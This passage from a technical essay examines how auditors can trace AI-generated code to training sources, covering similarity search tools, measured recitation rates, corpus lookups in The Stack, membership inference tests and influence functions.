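| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 240 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 59.1 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

The two-stage search does better than either of its parts alone on fragments of 60 tokens (about six and a half lines of code) or more. On very short fragments it does worse than Winnowing, because the first stage often leaves the right file out of its 100 candidates and the second stage can't recover it. Averaged over all lengths, the first stage missed the right file about 21% of the time.

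OLMoTrace does badly on longer fragments because each renamed variable interrupts an exact match. The remaining matches are short and occur in many files, so they no longer identify the right file. At 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scores 45 points below HybridSourceTracker, but the comparison is slightly unfair because OLMoTrace's test used only renamed code, while HybridSourceTracker's score comes from the half-and-half mixture. This probably explains little of the gap, since tripling the chance of renaming from 20% to 60% lowered HybridSourceTracker's score by only about three points on average.

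Speed is the main reason to add the first stage. Gurioli and colleagues estimated from their timings that Winnowing search time grows as $N^{1.06}$, where $N$ is the number of files. Going from 100,000 files to the roughly three billion in the Stack v2 would make the search about 54,000 times slower. Embedding search time grows with the logarithm of $N$, so it would only about double. The published times for the largest collections are extrapolations.

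The accuracy figures are harder to extrapolate to The Stack v2, which has about 30,000 times as many files as the test collection, so many more files will resemble any given fragment. Both SourceTracker and Winnowing became less accurate as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 files. The near-perfect scores for long fragments also come from an easy task, since 59% of the 480-token queries contained the entire source snippet.

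A more important limitation for an audit is that every query in the test had a source in the collection. A model's output may have none, and the tool will still return its closest candidates. An auditor therefore needs to know how similar a candidate must be before it deserves attention.

Gurioli and colleagues asked a language model to rate how clearly a fragment came from a file, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 60-token fragments, the average rating was 4.5 for the true source and 2.2 for wrong files that the tool had suggested. A reviewer could use such ratings to discard many false candidates, although three models gave the same rating in only 44% of cases.

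### Does matching work on what models really write?

Models can do much more to code than cut a fragment from a file and rename a few variables. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave coding agents a copy of an open-source Python project and asked them to rewrite it from the ground up with a new architecture. The agents then repaired their code until it passed a fixed set of tests or the attempt ended, and no person edited it. Because the original was in the workspace, the researchers knew the source of every rewrite. The agents retrieved the source at run time rather than recalling it from training, but the problem of recognising it in the output is the same.

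Three agents each rewrote six projects three times, and the 54 rewrites were compared with their originals using JPlag. JPlag ignores names and layout and reports how much of two programs consists of matching runs of at least 12 tokens. The median similarity was 12.6%, and 42 rewrites scored below 25%. Rewrites of unrelated projects scored up to 10.5% when compared with each other. By this measure, 22 of the 54 rewrites were no more similar to their originals than unrelated code might be.

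Scores also varied greatly between runs of the same agent with the same prompt. On one project, three such runs scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored 17.2% or less, so anyone who wanted a low score could run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring result.

In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released a new version, written with an AI agent, under a more permissive licence. The original programmer objected, and the maintainer replied that JPlag had found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version. Moumoula and colleagues take no side, but their results show that a score this low could come from either independent work or a rewrite made from the original.

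JPlag still recognised simpler rewrites. When the researchers asked five agents to keep one project's file layout and rewrite it line by line, the median similarity was 64%. A high score is therefore good evidence of copying, but a low score is weak evidence either way. Winnowing would probably fail on the same ground-up rewrites, since it also depends on shared strings.

Moumoula and colleagues then looked for subtler traces. The rewrites kept 54% of the outside libraries that the originals had used, compared with 10% for unrelated projects. This overlap is weak evidence of a common origin, because programs that do the same task, such as face-swapping, need much the same libraries. When one of the researchers wrote a new program for each task without copying the original, those programs also used 54% of the originals' libraries. Distinctive strings, constants and function calls didn't separate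 the rewrites from these independent programs either. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, because it had only one independent program per project, all written by the same person.

An auditor can apply the same check to any suspected source. If independently written programs for the same task resemble the source as much as the model's output does, the resemblance comes from the task.

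### How often do models reproduce existing code?

The best-known early measurement came from GitHub (2021), where an engineer named Ziegler examined the 453,780 Python suggestions that the coding assistant Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees in an internal trial. A program searched the suggestions for passages of at least 60 words that also occurred in the training data, counting each punctuation mark as a word and ignoring spaces and line breaks. It found such passages in 473 suggestions.

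Ziegler sorted these by hand. Removing repeats left 185. Of those, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do a common task. The other 41 were what Ziegler called recitation, or one in about 11,000 suggestions. A typical user would have seen one every ten weeks.

Each of the 41 passages occurred in at least 10 files of the training data, and 35 occurred in more than 100. The most frequent, the text of the GNU General Public License, appeared more than 700,000 times. Most recitations came near the beginning of a file, when Copilot had little context.

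A model is most likely to repeat verbatim the passages that have the most copies, and a search for the source returns all of those copies. The earliest copy may have contributed no more to the model than the others, so the candidate source is again the whole copy family.

*LiCoEval*, a 2025 benchmark, tests 14 models for "striking similarity", a resemblance too close for independent creation to be a plausible explanation. Even the top performers produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases, roughly 100 to 220 times Ziegler's rate. Most of the models also failed to give accurate licence information for that code.

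Ziegler counted suggestions made during ordinary work, many of them probably short, while *LiCoEval* tested models on chosen tasks and used a different standard, so the two results don't show that models now copy 100 times as often. The prompt also has a large effect on how much a model copies. *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 study, used prompts built from licensed code to draw out copies and found violations in every model it tested. Liu and colleagues' *Infini-gram* study found that text from Llama 2 matched their collection in longer stretches when the model always chose the most likely next token than when it chose with some randomness.

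These rates don't transfer directly to the agents of late 2026, which write whole patches inside existing projects. Ziegler's observation about context suggests that exact copying should be rare in such patches, because the surrounding code is specific to the project. The rates also exclude cases where a model relies on its training data without producing a close copy.

### Links and code references in AI products

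Some assistants offer links alongside the code they write, and a user might take these for its sources. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, tested whether they are, using Bing CoPilot and Gemini. They asked for code for common tasks in six programming languages and set aside trivial answers. Two people then checked each of the 1,520 links and judged whether the generated code was likely to have come from the linked page, paying particular attention to distinctive names and values.

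| | Bing CoPilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a non-trivial answer | 175 | 173 |
| Tasks with at least one link to a likely source | 115 (66%) | 11 (6%) |
| Links provided | 1,006 | 514 |
| Links to a likely source | 213 (21%) | 14 (3%) |

The counts of tasks and likely sources are sums of the paper's results for each language. The abstract describes the 66% as a share of links, but that figure matches the share of tasks. Either way, Gemini's links were almost useless for finding a source, and a Bing CoPilot user would have had to read about five links to find one likely source. Both products have changed since the researchers ran the study in 2024.

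The links were also weak evidence of what the model had drawn on, since both assistants appear to look for them after writing the code. When the researchers asked which link had the code most similar to the answer, Bing CoPilot never picked a relevant one in 30 attempts, and Gemini picked one four times. Occasionally the code itself was better evidence. One Python answer included the web address of a GeeksforGeeks tutorial, and a linked page on that site contained identical code.

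Bifolco and colleagues couldn't rule out that code on some of the web pages was copied from the models. They found 29 linked pages that had changed after the models' last known training date. This problem grows as more public code comes from AI. Software Heritage's visit dates can rule out such copying for some files, since a file saved before a model's knowledge cutoff can't be a copy of that model's output.

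Other tools start from the generated code instead of the user's question. Ziegler proposed in 2021 that Copilot should show users when a suggestion matched its training data and where the match came from. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) describes a similar feature, which searches known public code for matches to Copilot's output. The feature may miss partial matches, and it is of little use to somebody working on an open-source project, because new code there is supposed to repeat parts of the existing code.

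Companies that check licences have adapted their products to match generated code to its sources. Synopsys' *open source security* describes Black Duck, which looks for fragments of open-source code in a program, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and reports the original project and its licence. A webinar on OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) presented research that used SCANOSS, a similar scanner, to compare model output with open-source code in general. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a research tool that searches the web for similar code and filters the results by similarity.

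These tools work with any model because they don't need its training data. HybridSourceTracker and OLMoTrace do need it, so they only work with models whose developers have published the data or will let others search it. But they can show that the matching file was in the training set.

Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025) includes plans to compare generated code with billions of archived files, using both text algorithms and embeddings. Files in the Stack v2 carry Software Heritage identifiers, so an auditor who finds a match there can look up its commits and dates in the archive. If a model's training data is undisclosed, the auditor would still need separate evidence that the model trained on the matching file or one of its copies.

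## Can an auditor establish that a source was in the training data?

A model can depend on an older source only if that source, or a copy of it, was in its training data. If the developer has published the data, an auditor can search it for the source. Most developers of leading models keep their data private, so unless a law forces them to disclose it, an auditor has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the source, which is much less reliable.

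### Looking up a source in The Stack v2

The Stack v2 is the easiest large code corpus to search, because its files came from the Software Heritage archive. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) built it to train the StarCoder2 family of open models, as they describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They started with the archive's graph as of 6 September 2023 and kept the latest commit on the main branch of each GitHub repository. They left out code under commercial or copyleft licences (a copyleft licence requires modified versions to stay open), and for training they also removed near-duplicates and automatically generated files. They published the archive identifiers of the source files.

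To check a suspected source, an auditor can:

1. Use the archives to list the source's copy family, including earlier and later versions of the file.
2. Compute the Git hash of each version and search the published list for it.
3. Sort the matches into versions with the flaw and versions with the fix.
4. Search the rest of the training data, such as bug reports and documentation, for text that describes the flaw.

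The first step matters because a corpus may contain a project's code only as copies in other projects. Jahanshahi and Mockus found about 2.9 million blobs in The Stack v2 that, according to World of Code, first appeared in projects with restrictive licences. The dataset listed these blobs under other projects, with a permissive licence or none. An auditor who searched only for the original projects would have missed them.

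A match is nearly conclusive for a model trained on exactly that list. It is not evidence about other models unless their developers used the same data. The training text may also differ slightly from the archived file. A discussion hosted by Hugging Face explains that the developers removed personal data, such as e-mail addresses, before training, but that the archived files still contain it.

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a larger successor, with code from 224 million repositories, that is harder to link to the archives. Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly, finishing in August 2025, and identifies each file by the plain SHA-1 hash of its text. Git's hash of the same file is different, and an auditor can't convert one to the other without the file itself. Commits are easier to link because the corpus records the Git identifier of the commit it took from each repository.

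### How much of the corpus is out of date?

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code to look for commits that replaced blobs in The Stack v2. They counted a replacement as a bug fix if the commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as a fix for a known vulnerability if the message contained a CVE number.

In a random sample of 1 in 128 blobs, 17.3% had a newer version somewhere in public code, which corresponds to about 101 million blobs in the whole dataset. In a separate sample of commits, 17.31% of the outdated blobs had a replacement that counted as a bug fix. (The two percentages are similar by coincidence.) Together, the samples suggest that the dataset holds around 17 million file versions that somebody later fixed.

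That total is rough. The second sample consists of commits rather than blobs, so it over-represents files that many commits have changed. When the researchers checked 20 of the supposed fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. The keyword search would also miss a fix with a vague message such as "update parser".

The smaller, cleaned-up version of the dataset had fewer outdated files, about 10%. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched all of it for known vulnerabilities and found 6,947 distinct CVE numbers in the messages of commits that had replaced its files. Some of those files may not have contained the flaw, since a commit that repairs one file can also change others. But many fixes don't mention a CVE number, so the number of repaired flaws could be higher.

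Half of the replacements dated from June 2020 or earlier, so most existed well before Lozhkov and colleagues built the corpus. The study didn't measure how often the corpus contained both the flawed and repaired versions. The corpus must contain some repaired versions, because about 36% of the sampled blobs were edits of an earlier version.

### Why finding the flawed file is not enough

An auditor who finds an ancestor of the buggy code in the corpus has shown exposure to the code, but not to the knowledge that it was wrong. Different items in the training data could teach a model different things:

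| Item in the training data | What a model could learn from it | How to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed file | How the code usually looks, including the mistake | Hash of the file |
| Repaired file | That a check belongs at this point | Hash of each version after the fix |
| Pull request with the fix | Which lines changed, and the reviewers' reasons | Search of the pull requests |
| Bug report or advisory | What the mistake is and what an attacker could do with it | Search of the text |

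The file identifiers cover only the first two rows. Lozhkov and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 on GitHub issues and pull requests, so a StarCoder2 model could have learned about a flaw from a discussion even if the repaired file was not in the training data. According to Hugging Face, The Stack v3 contains no issues, pull requests or commit history.

Removing near-duplicates can also separate a flaw from its fix. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face broke each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and grouped files whose sets of sequences had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. For the training version, it kept one file from each group, preferring the one from the repository with the most stars.

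Suppose that a file has 1,000 tokens and a fix adds ten more in one place. If all the sequences are different, the old version has 996 of them and the new version 1,006, and they share 992. Their similarity is

$$J=\frac{992}{996+1006-992}\approx 0.98$$

The flawed and repaired files would almost certainly end up in the same group, so the training version would contain only one of them. The choice depends largely on which repository is more popular.

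The full version of The Stack v3 keeps all the near-duplicates and labels each with its group number. A group is close to a ready-made copy family, but an auditor still needs to check it for files that don't belong and copies that are missing. A chain of small differences can connect two files that are not very similar to each other, and the grouping would miss a function pasted into a much larger file.

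### Membership inference for closed models

If the training data is secret, an auditor can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The auditor computes a score for the item and classifies it as training data if the score passes a threshold. This test is unnecessary for a fix that appeared only after the model's knowledge cutoff.

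The simplest score is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a file $x$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the loss of model $M$ is

$$L(x;M)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_M(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the file was a member.

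But some files are easy to predict anyway. Suppose that the model has a loss of 0.6 on a standard licence notice and 1.1 on an unusual parser. The loss alone would point to the licence. One remedy is to subtract the loss from that of a reference model $R$, which should have trained on similar data but not on the file in question:

$$s(x)=L(x;R)-L(x;M)$$

If the reference model's loss is 0.6 on the licence and 1.5 on the parser, the licence scores 0 and the parser 0.4, so the parser is now the better candidate. In practice, a suitable reference model for code is hard to find, because other developers have probably trained their models on the same public repositories.

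LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, is a stronger and far more expensive test. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the file and some without it, and records the loss of each. (These two groups are the same IN and OUT models that define counterfactual memorization.) The score compares how well the loss of the model under audit, $L$, fits each group:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(L\mid x\text{ in training})}{p(L\mid x\text{ not in training})}$$

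LiRA provides only weak evidence when one file barely changes the model. Suppose that models trained with the file have an average loss of 0.97, models trained without it have an average loss of 1.00, and both groups' losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the audited model's loss is 0.90, the likelihood ratio in favor of the file having been in the training data is only about 1.3. If the averages were 0.95 and 1.20 instead, the same loss would give a ratio of about 79.

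### How often is a positive result right?

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The AUC averages over all thresholds, but an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations will use a strict one. A more useful figure for that auditor is the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members that the test flags) at a low false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members that it flags). A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two:

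$$\text{odds after the test}=\text{odds before the test}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

In *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on Python functions. With the threshold set to flag 5% of functions that were not in the training data, the loss-based test flagged 10.6% of those that were. At these rates, if an auditor had 1,000 candidate files and 100 were in the training data, the test would flag about 11 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. About four out of five flagged files would therefore be false positives.

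### Results on ordinary text

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence from that year. The researchers ran five tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public collection called the Pile. Because the Pile has separate training and test sets from the same sources, the researchers knew which items were in the training data (members) and could compare them with similar items that were not (non-members).

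On everything except GitHub code, the AUCs were below 0.6, and most were close to 0.5. Duan and colleagues say the scores are low mainly because models train on most of their data only about once, which leaves little trace of each item, and because members and non-members share a lot of text.

The AUCs reached 0.72 on GitHub code. This is odd because shared text should make members harder to recognise, and code had the most of it. On average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in a GitHub test file also occurred in the training data. Something else must have made the members easier to recognise, so an auditor would be unwise to expect the same result on other collections of code.

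Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they took their members from before a model's knowledge cutoff and their non-members from after it, so a test could succeed by recognising recent text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that criticise this design, including *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024). A blind baseline guesses membership from the text alone, so a test that does worse gives no evidence that it detects training.

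Hayes and colleagues then asked whether the weak results came from weak tests. They trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and one billion parameters, to run LiRA with 128 reference models per test. When the models had seen each text once and had a typical amount of training data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, which suggests that more computing power wouldn't help much.

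Repetition made training data easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Code could therefore be somewhat easier to test than other text, because Lozhkov and colleagues allowed up to five passes over their data and popular code exists in many copies.

The results for individual texts were still unstable. Changing the order of the training data could change whether LiRA called a text a member. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 713 were members, and Hayes and colleagues couldn't get the model to reproduce any of those 713 in a realistic number of attempts. A model's failure to reproduce a source is therefore poor evidence that the source wasn't in the training data.

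### Results on code

Li and colleagues ran nine membership tests on eight code models. They used functions from two known training corpora as members and functions from GitHub repositories or commits dated after 1 January 2024 as non-members. On Python, eight of the nine tests had an average AUC of about 0.61 or less.

One of the eight tests was designed for code. It rewrites the prompt without changing what the code does, then checks how the model's completions change. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) reports that the test consistently beat other methods on two programming benchmarks. In the retest by Li and colleagues, its average AUC was 0.565, below that of the simple loss.

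The ninth test, ReCaLL, reached 0.796. It measures how much a model's loss on a function changes when known non-member functions come before it in the prompt. But those functions came from the same recent code as the test's non-members and shared many phrases with them, so ReCaLL may have scored well mostly by recognising recent code.

Two other results support this suspicion. Li and colleagues repeated the loss-based test with the same members and models but newer non-members. The AUC rose from 0.578 with the original non-members to 0.629 with code from late 2025 and 0.738 with code from 2026. The models' exposure to the members hadn't changed, so the AUC must have risen because the newer code was less familiar to the models. The loss-based test also did best on the two CodeLlama models, although no public document shows that they trained on either corpus. They may well have seen much of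 the same public code, but the test can't confirm it.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tried to remove such shortcuts. The organisers chose non-members from a collection that excludes near-duplicates of The Stack v2. They then trained a simple program to tell members from non-members by their words and kept only the files it got wrong. Most methods had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.61 on these files. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, which the contestants couldn't use during development.

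SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and text in quotation marks. It also examines the numbers the model computes internally while processing the file, which an outsider can't do with a closed model. Its success is the best evidence so far that code models retain a usable trace of individual files. However, the members and non-members still came from two different collections, and the word filter may have left differences between them that a method trained on labelled examples could pick up.

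### Combining weak evidence from many files

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as all the files in a project, rather than testing each file separately. Hayes and colleagues cite *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a version for language models. The auditor compares the scores of the suspect files with those of similar files that the developer can't have used, and applies a statistical test to the difference.

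A calculation shows why this can work. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.6 means that their averages differ by about 0.36 standard deviations. With $n$ independent files in each group, the expected test statistic is

$$z\approx 0.36\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

For 50 files this is 1.8, which is weak evidence. For 200 files it is 3.6, which would happen by chance about once in 6,000 cases.

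This calculation assumes that the files are independent, but files from one project often have the same authors and style, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the scores within each group had a correlation of just 0.1, the 200 files would be worth only about 10 independent files, and $z$ would fall to about 0.8. Near-copies of a single file are even more alike, so an auditor can't turn a weak result into a strong one by testing 200 copies.

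Suitable comparison files are also hard to find, because they have to match the suspect files in age, language and purpose, and the auditor has to know that they were never in the training data. For a public project, nearly all the matching files were public too, so they may also have been in the training data. A company with unpublished code from the same period could use that, but few auditors have such code.

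Even a clear result would not answer the auditor's main question. It might show, for example, that the developer trained on MIT's Kerberos project, but not whether the training data included a version from after the 2007 fix.

### Near-copies make absent files look like members

Membership inference usually tests whether one exact item was in the training data. This is often the wrong test for code, because a model can learn the same thing from any copy. A near-copy in the training data can also make a file look like a member.

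Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this effect by distinguishing four situations:

| | No near-copy in training | Near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact item absent | A | B |
| Exact item present | C | D |

Researchers usually set the test's threshold by comparing sources in the training data with absent sources that have no near-copy there. They therefore don't know how often the test will flag an absent source that does have a near-copy. Liu and colleagues used news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different forms. They trained a Pythia model further on some of the articles and ran the LiRA test with a threshold that should have flagged 1% of absent articles. It flagged 99.7% of the absent articles that had a near-copy in the training data, but few of those without one.

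The overall false-positive rate depends on the share of absent items that have a near-copy in the training data, $\pi$:

$$\text{FPR}=(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_A+\pi\,\text{FPR}_B$$

If a fifth of the absent files had a near-copy, the rate would be $0.8\times 0.01+0.2\times 0.997$, or about 21%, instead of the intended 1%. The real share for code is unknown, but copying is common. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 15.5% of the blobs in The Stack v2 occur in more than one project, not counting edited copies.

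Removing near-duplicates didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed articles with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the model. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of absent articles, but the test still flagged at least 92% of those with a less similar copy in the training data. When they replaced the near-copies with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, the rate fell to 10%. The false flags therefore come mainly from shared text, and copied code usually shares a lot of text with its source.

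In an apparently contrary result, Duan and colleagues found that the tests often classified a member as a non-member after a few of its tokens were changed. Li and colleagues likewise found that renaming variables in the members lowered the AUC of the loss-based test on StarCoder2-7B from 0.608 to 0.548. When they also changed about a fifth of the lines, the AUC fell to 0.466, which means the edited members tended to have slightly higher loss than new code.

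The difference probably comes from how strong a trace the text left in the model and how the text was edited. Liu and colleagues trained on a small set of articles, with copies that journalists had edited naturally. The other two studies tested models trained on an enormous amount of data, and the artificial edits may have made the text harder to predict. An auditor of a large code model could therefore make errors in both directions. A file may appear to have been in the training data because of its copies, or an edited copy may look new although its original was in the training data.

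### Using the archives to test a copy family

For most disputes about a finding, an auditor only needs to know whether any member of the copy family was in the training data. This was also easier to detect in the experiment on news articles, where the AUC was 0.98 for detecting that some near-copy was present and 0.75 for detecting the exact article when near-copies were also present. The model had recently been trained on those articles, so both figures would probably be much lower for code that appeared early in a large model's training.

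An auditor can use archives to define the family of related code to test. Forks, identical blobs and earlier versions of the same file are easy to list, and a search for similar fragments can find some of the edited copies. The auditor can then train the reference models with and without the whole family.

A partial list of near-copies can still be useful. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the reference models some of the eight near-copies that the audited model had seen. When the reference models had one copy, the test flagged 70% of absent items instead of the intended 5%. With two copies it flagged 19%, and with four it flagged 6%. This suggests that an archive that finds half the copies could remove most of the false alarms, although nobody in these studies has tried it with code.

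To test whether a model was exposed to a fix, an auditor must first separate the flawed versions in a family from the repaired ones. The two versions of a file are usually near-copies, so a model that trained only on the flawed version may look as if it had trained on the repaired one. The auditor could address this by scoring only the lines that the fix added. In the Kerberos case, the auditor would show the model the function up to the point where the length check belongs, then measure the probability the model assigns to MIT's exact lines. The auditor would need to compare the result with similar checks from other code, because a model could predict a standard length check without having seen this one.

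### Archives can also clean up the non-members

*SrDetection* (2026) argues that repository dates are a poor way to separate members from non-members in code, because a function in a new repository may be copied from old code. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by looking for functions that used new programming interfaces or came from recent commits. They also removed any overlap between their members and non-members, but this would catch only copies of the sampled members, not copies of other files in the training data.

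Hidden members make a test look worse than it is. If a share $c$ of the supposed non-members were really in the training data, the measured AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\text{AUC}+\frac{c}{2}$$

A test with a true AUC of 0.70 would appear to have an AUC of 0.64 if 30% of the non-members were really members. Using recent code as the non-members has the opposite effect, because its unfamiliar names and interfaces make the test look better than it is. A published AUC could contain both errors, and they may not cancel out.

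World of Code's map from each blob to its earliest date can help with the first problem. An auditor can drop any supposed non-member whose exact content was public before the cutoff, then search for similar fragments to catch edited copies. Old code that a company published only recently could help with the second, because its style is old but no public crawl could have included it before its release. Both methods rely on the archive's coverage and on correct dates, so some members will still be mistaken for non-members.

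### How much would a test add in the FreeBSD case?

Suppose an auditor already thinks there is a 90% chance that Claude trained on some copy of the 2007 Kerberos fix, because it was in so many public places. Suppose also the loss-based test works as well on this fix as it did on the Python functions, flagging 10.6% of members and 5% of non-members. A positive result would raise the probability to about 95%, and a negative one would lower it to about 89%.

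Most outsiders couldn't run that test, because it requires token probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. The public record of how widely the fix had spread is better evidence of exposure than the test result would be. Anthropic, which has the training data, could search it for the advisory and the repaired file.

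## Can influence functions show which training files mattered?

If the 2007 Kerberos fix turned up in Anthropic's training data, that would show the model was exposed to it, but not that the model's finding depended on it. Testing for dependence would mean retraining the model without the fix, which is too expensive for a large model. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate the result of that retraining from a single trained model.

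In experiments on small models, influence functions have identified groups of training items that mattered, which researchers confirmed by removing the items and retraining. They are much less reliable for estimating how much a single file mattered, especially if the file has many copies. They also require the model's weights and training data, so only the developer can properly apply them to a closed model.

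### How the estimate works

Suppose that a model has parameters $\theta$ (its weights) and that $L(z,\theta)$ is its loss on a training item $z$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ items. Now give one item $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

With $\epsilon=0$, this is the original model. Each item starts with a weight of $1/n$, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$ altogether. The estimate then takes three steps:

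1. At the lowest point of the loss, its slope is zero in every direction. The slopes form a list called the gradient, written $\nabla$, with one number per parameter. So

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

2. If $\epsilon$ changes slightly, the parameters have to shift to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the equation at $\epsilon=0$ gives the size of this shift:

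$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

3. Let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the text of a bug report. The chain rule converts the shift in the parameters into a change in that output:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

In the last formula, $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the loss on the training item, and $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the direction to move them to raise the output. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope of the loss changes as each parameter changes. It measures how firmly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place, and its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move.

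Suppose that a model has one parameter and 100 training items, and that $\nabla f=3$, $H=4$ and $\nabla L=-2$. The influence is $-3\times\frac{1}{4}\times(-2)=1.5$. Removing the item means setting $\epsilon$ to $-0.01$, so the log-probability of the report should fall by 0.015, which makes the report about 1.5% less likely. If the other data constrained the parameter ten times more strongly ($H=40$), the effect would be a tenth as large.

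The sign convention differs between papers because some define $f$ as a loss instead of a log-probability, and some report the effect of removing an item instead of adding weight to it.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 49 billion billion entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about 98 exabytes, some 16,000 times the storage of the whole Software Heritage archive, and a computer would then have to invert the table. Researchers use approximations instead:

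| Method | What replaces the Hessian |
|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing. It only measures how similar the two gradients are |
| TrackStar | A smaller table, estimated from compressed gradients |
| K-FAC | A separate block for each layer, built from two small tables |
| EK-FAC | The same as K-FAC, with a correction that takes another pass over the data |

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries. The two small tables that K-FAC stores instead have 34 million entries in total.

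The gradients also take a lot of computation, because the program needs one for every training item. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that ranking all the training data for a single query takes about as much computation as training the model. They therefore scored a sample of the data.

The derivation also assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss, which developers of large models rarely attempt. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) reports that Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence scores agreed poorly with the results of removing an item and retraining. They found better agreement with a test that removes the item but penalises the new model for departing from the original model's predictions. An influence score is therefore closer to measuring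 how a model would respond to a small change in its data than to measuring dependence, which is what a model trained without the file would have done.

### Facts and procedures

Influence functions come from a branch of statistics that studies how sensitive results are to individual data points. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation to apply them to language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They found that in larger models, the most influential training text had a more abstract connection to the output.

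Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar to search a model's entire training set. Their model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it in an index that every later query can use. The index took 87 terabytes. An index of the three billion files in The Stack v2 would take about 700 terabytes, even if each file counted as a single passage.

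The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, on 5,415 facts such as the country where a college is located. BM25 returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. They then trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The average increase was 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. So the passages that most affected the model often did not state the fact.

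Some of TrackStar's results were reasonable anyway. For a question about a man's native language, the first result gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is good evidence for Dutch. Others were irrelevant. For a question about the city where Cadillac began, the first result was an advertisement for a gaming podcast. TrackStar also retrieved fewer relevant passages for facts that occurred more than 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned these facts so early that their gradients had almost vanished by the end of training. If so, a widely copied file could get a low score because the model learned it so well.

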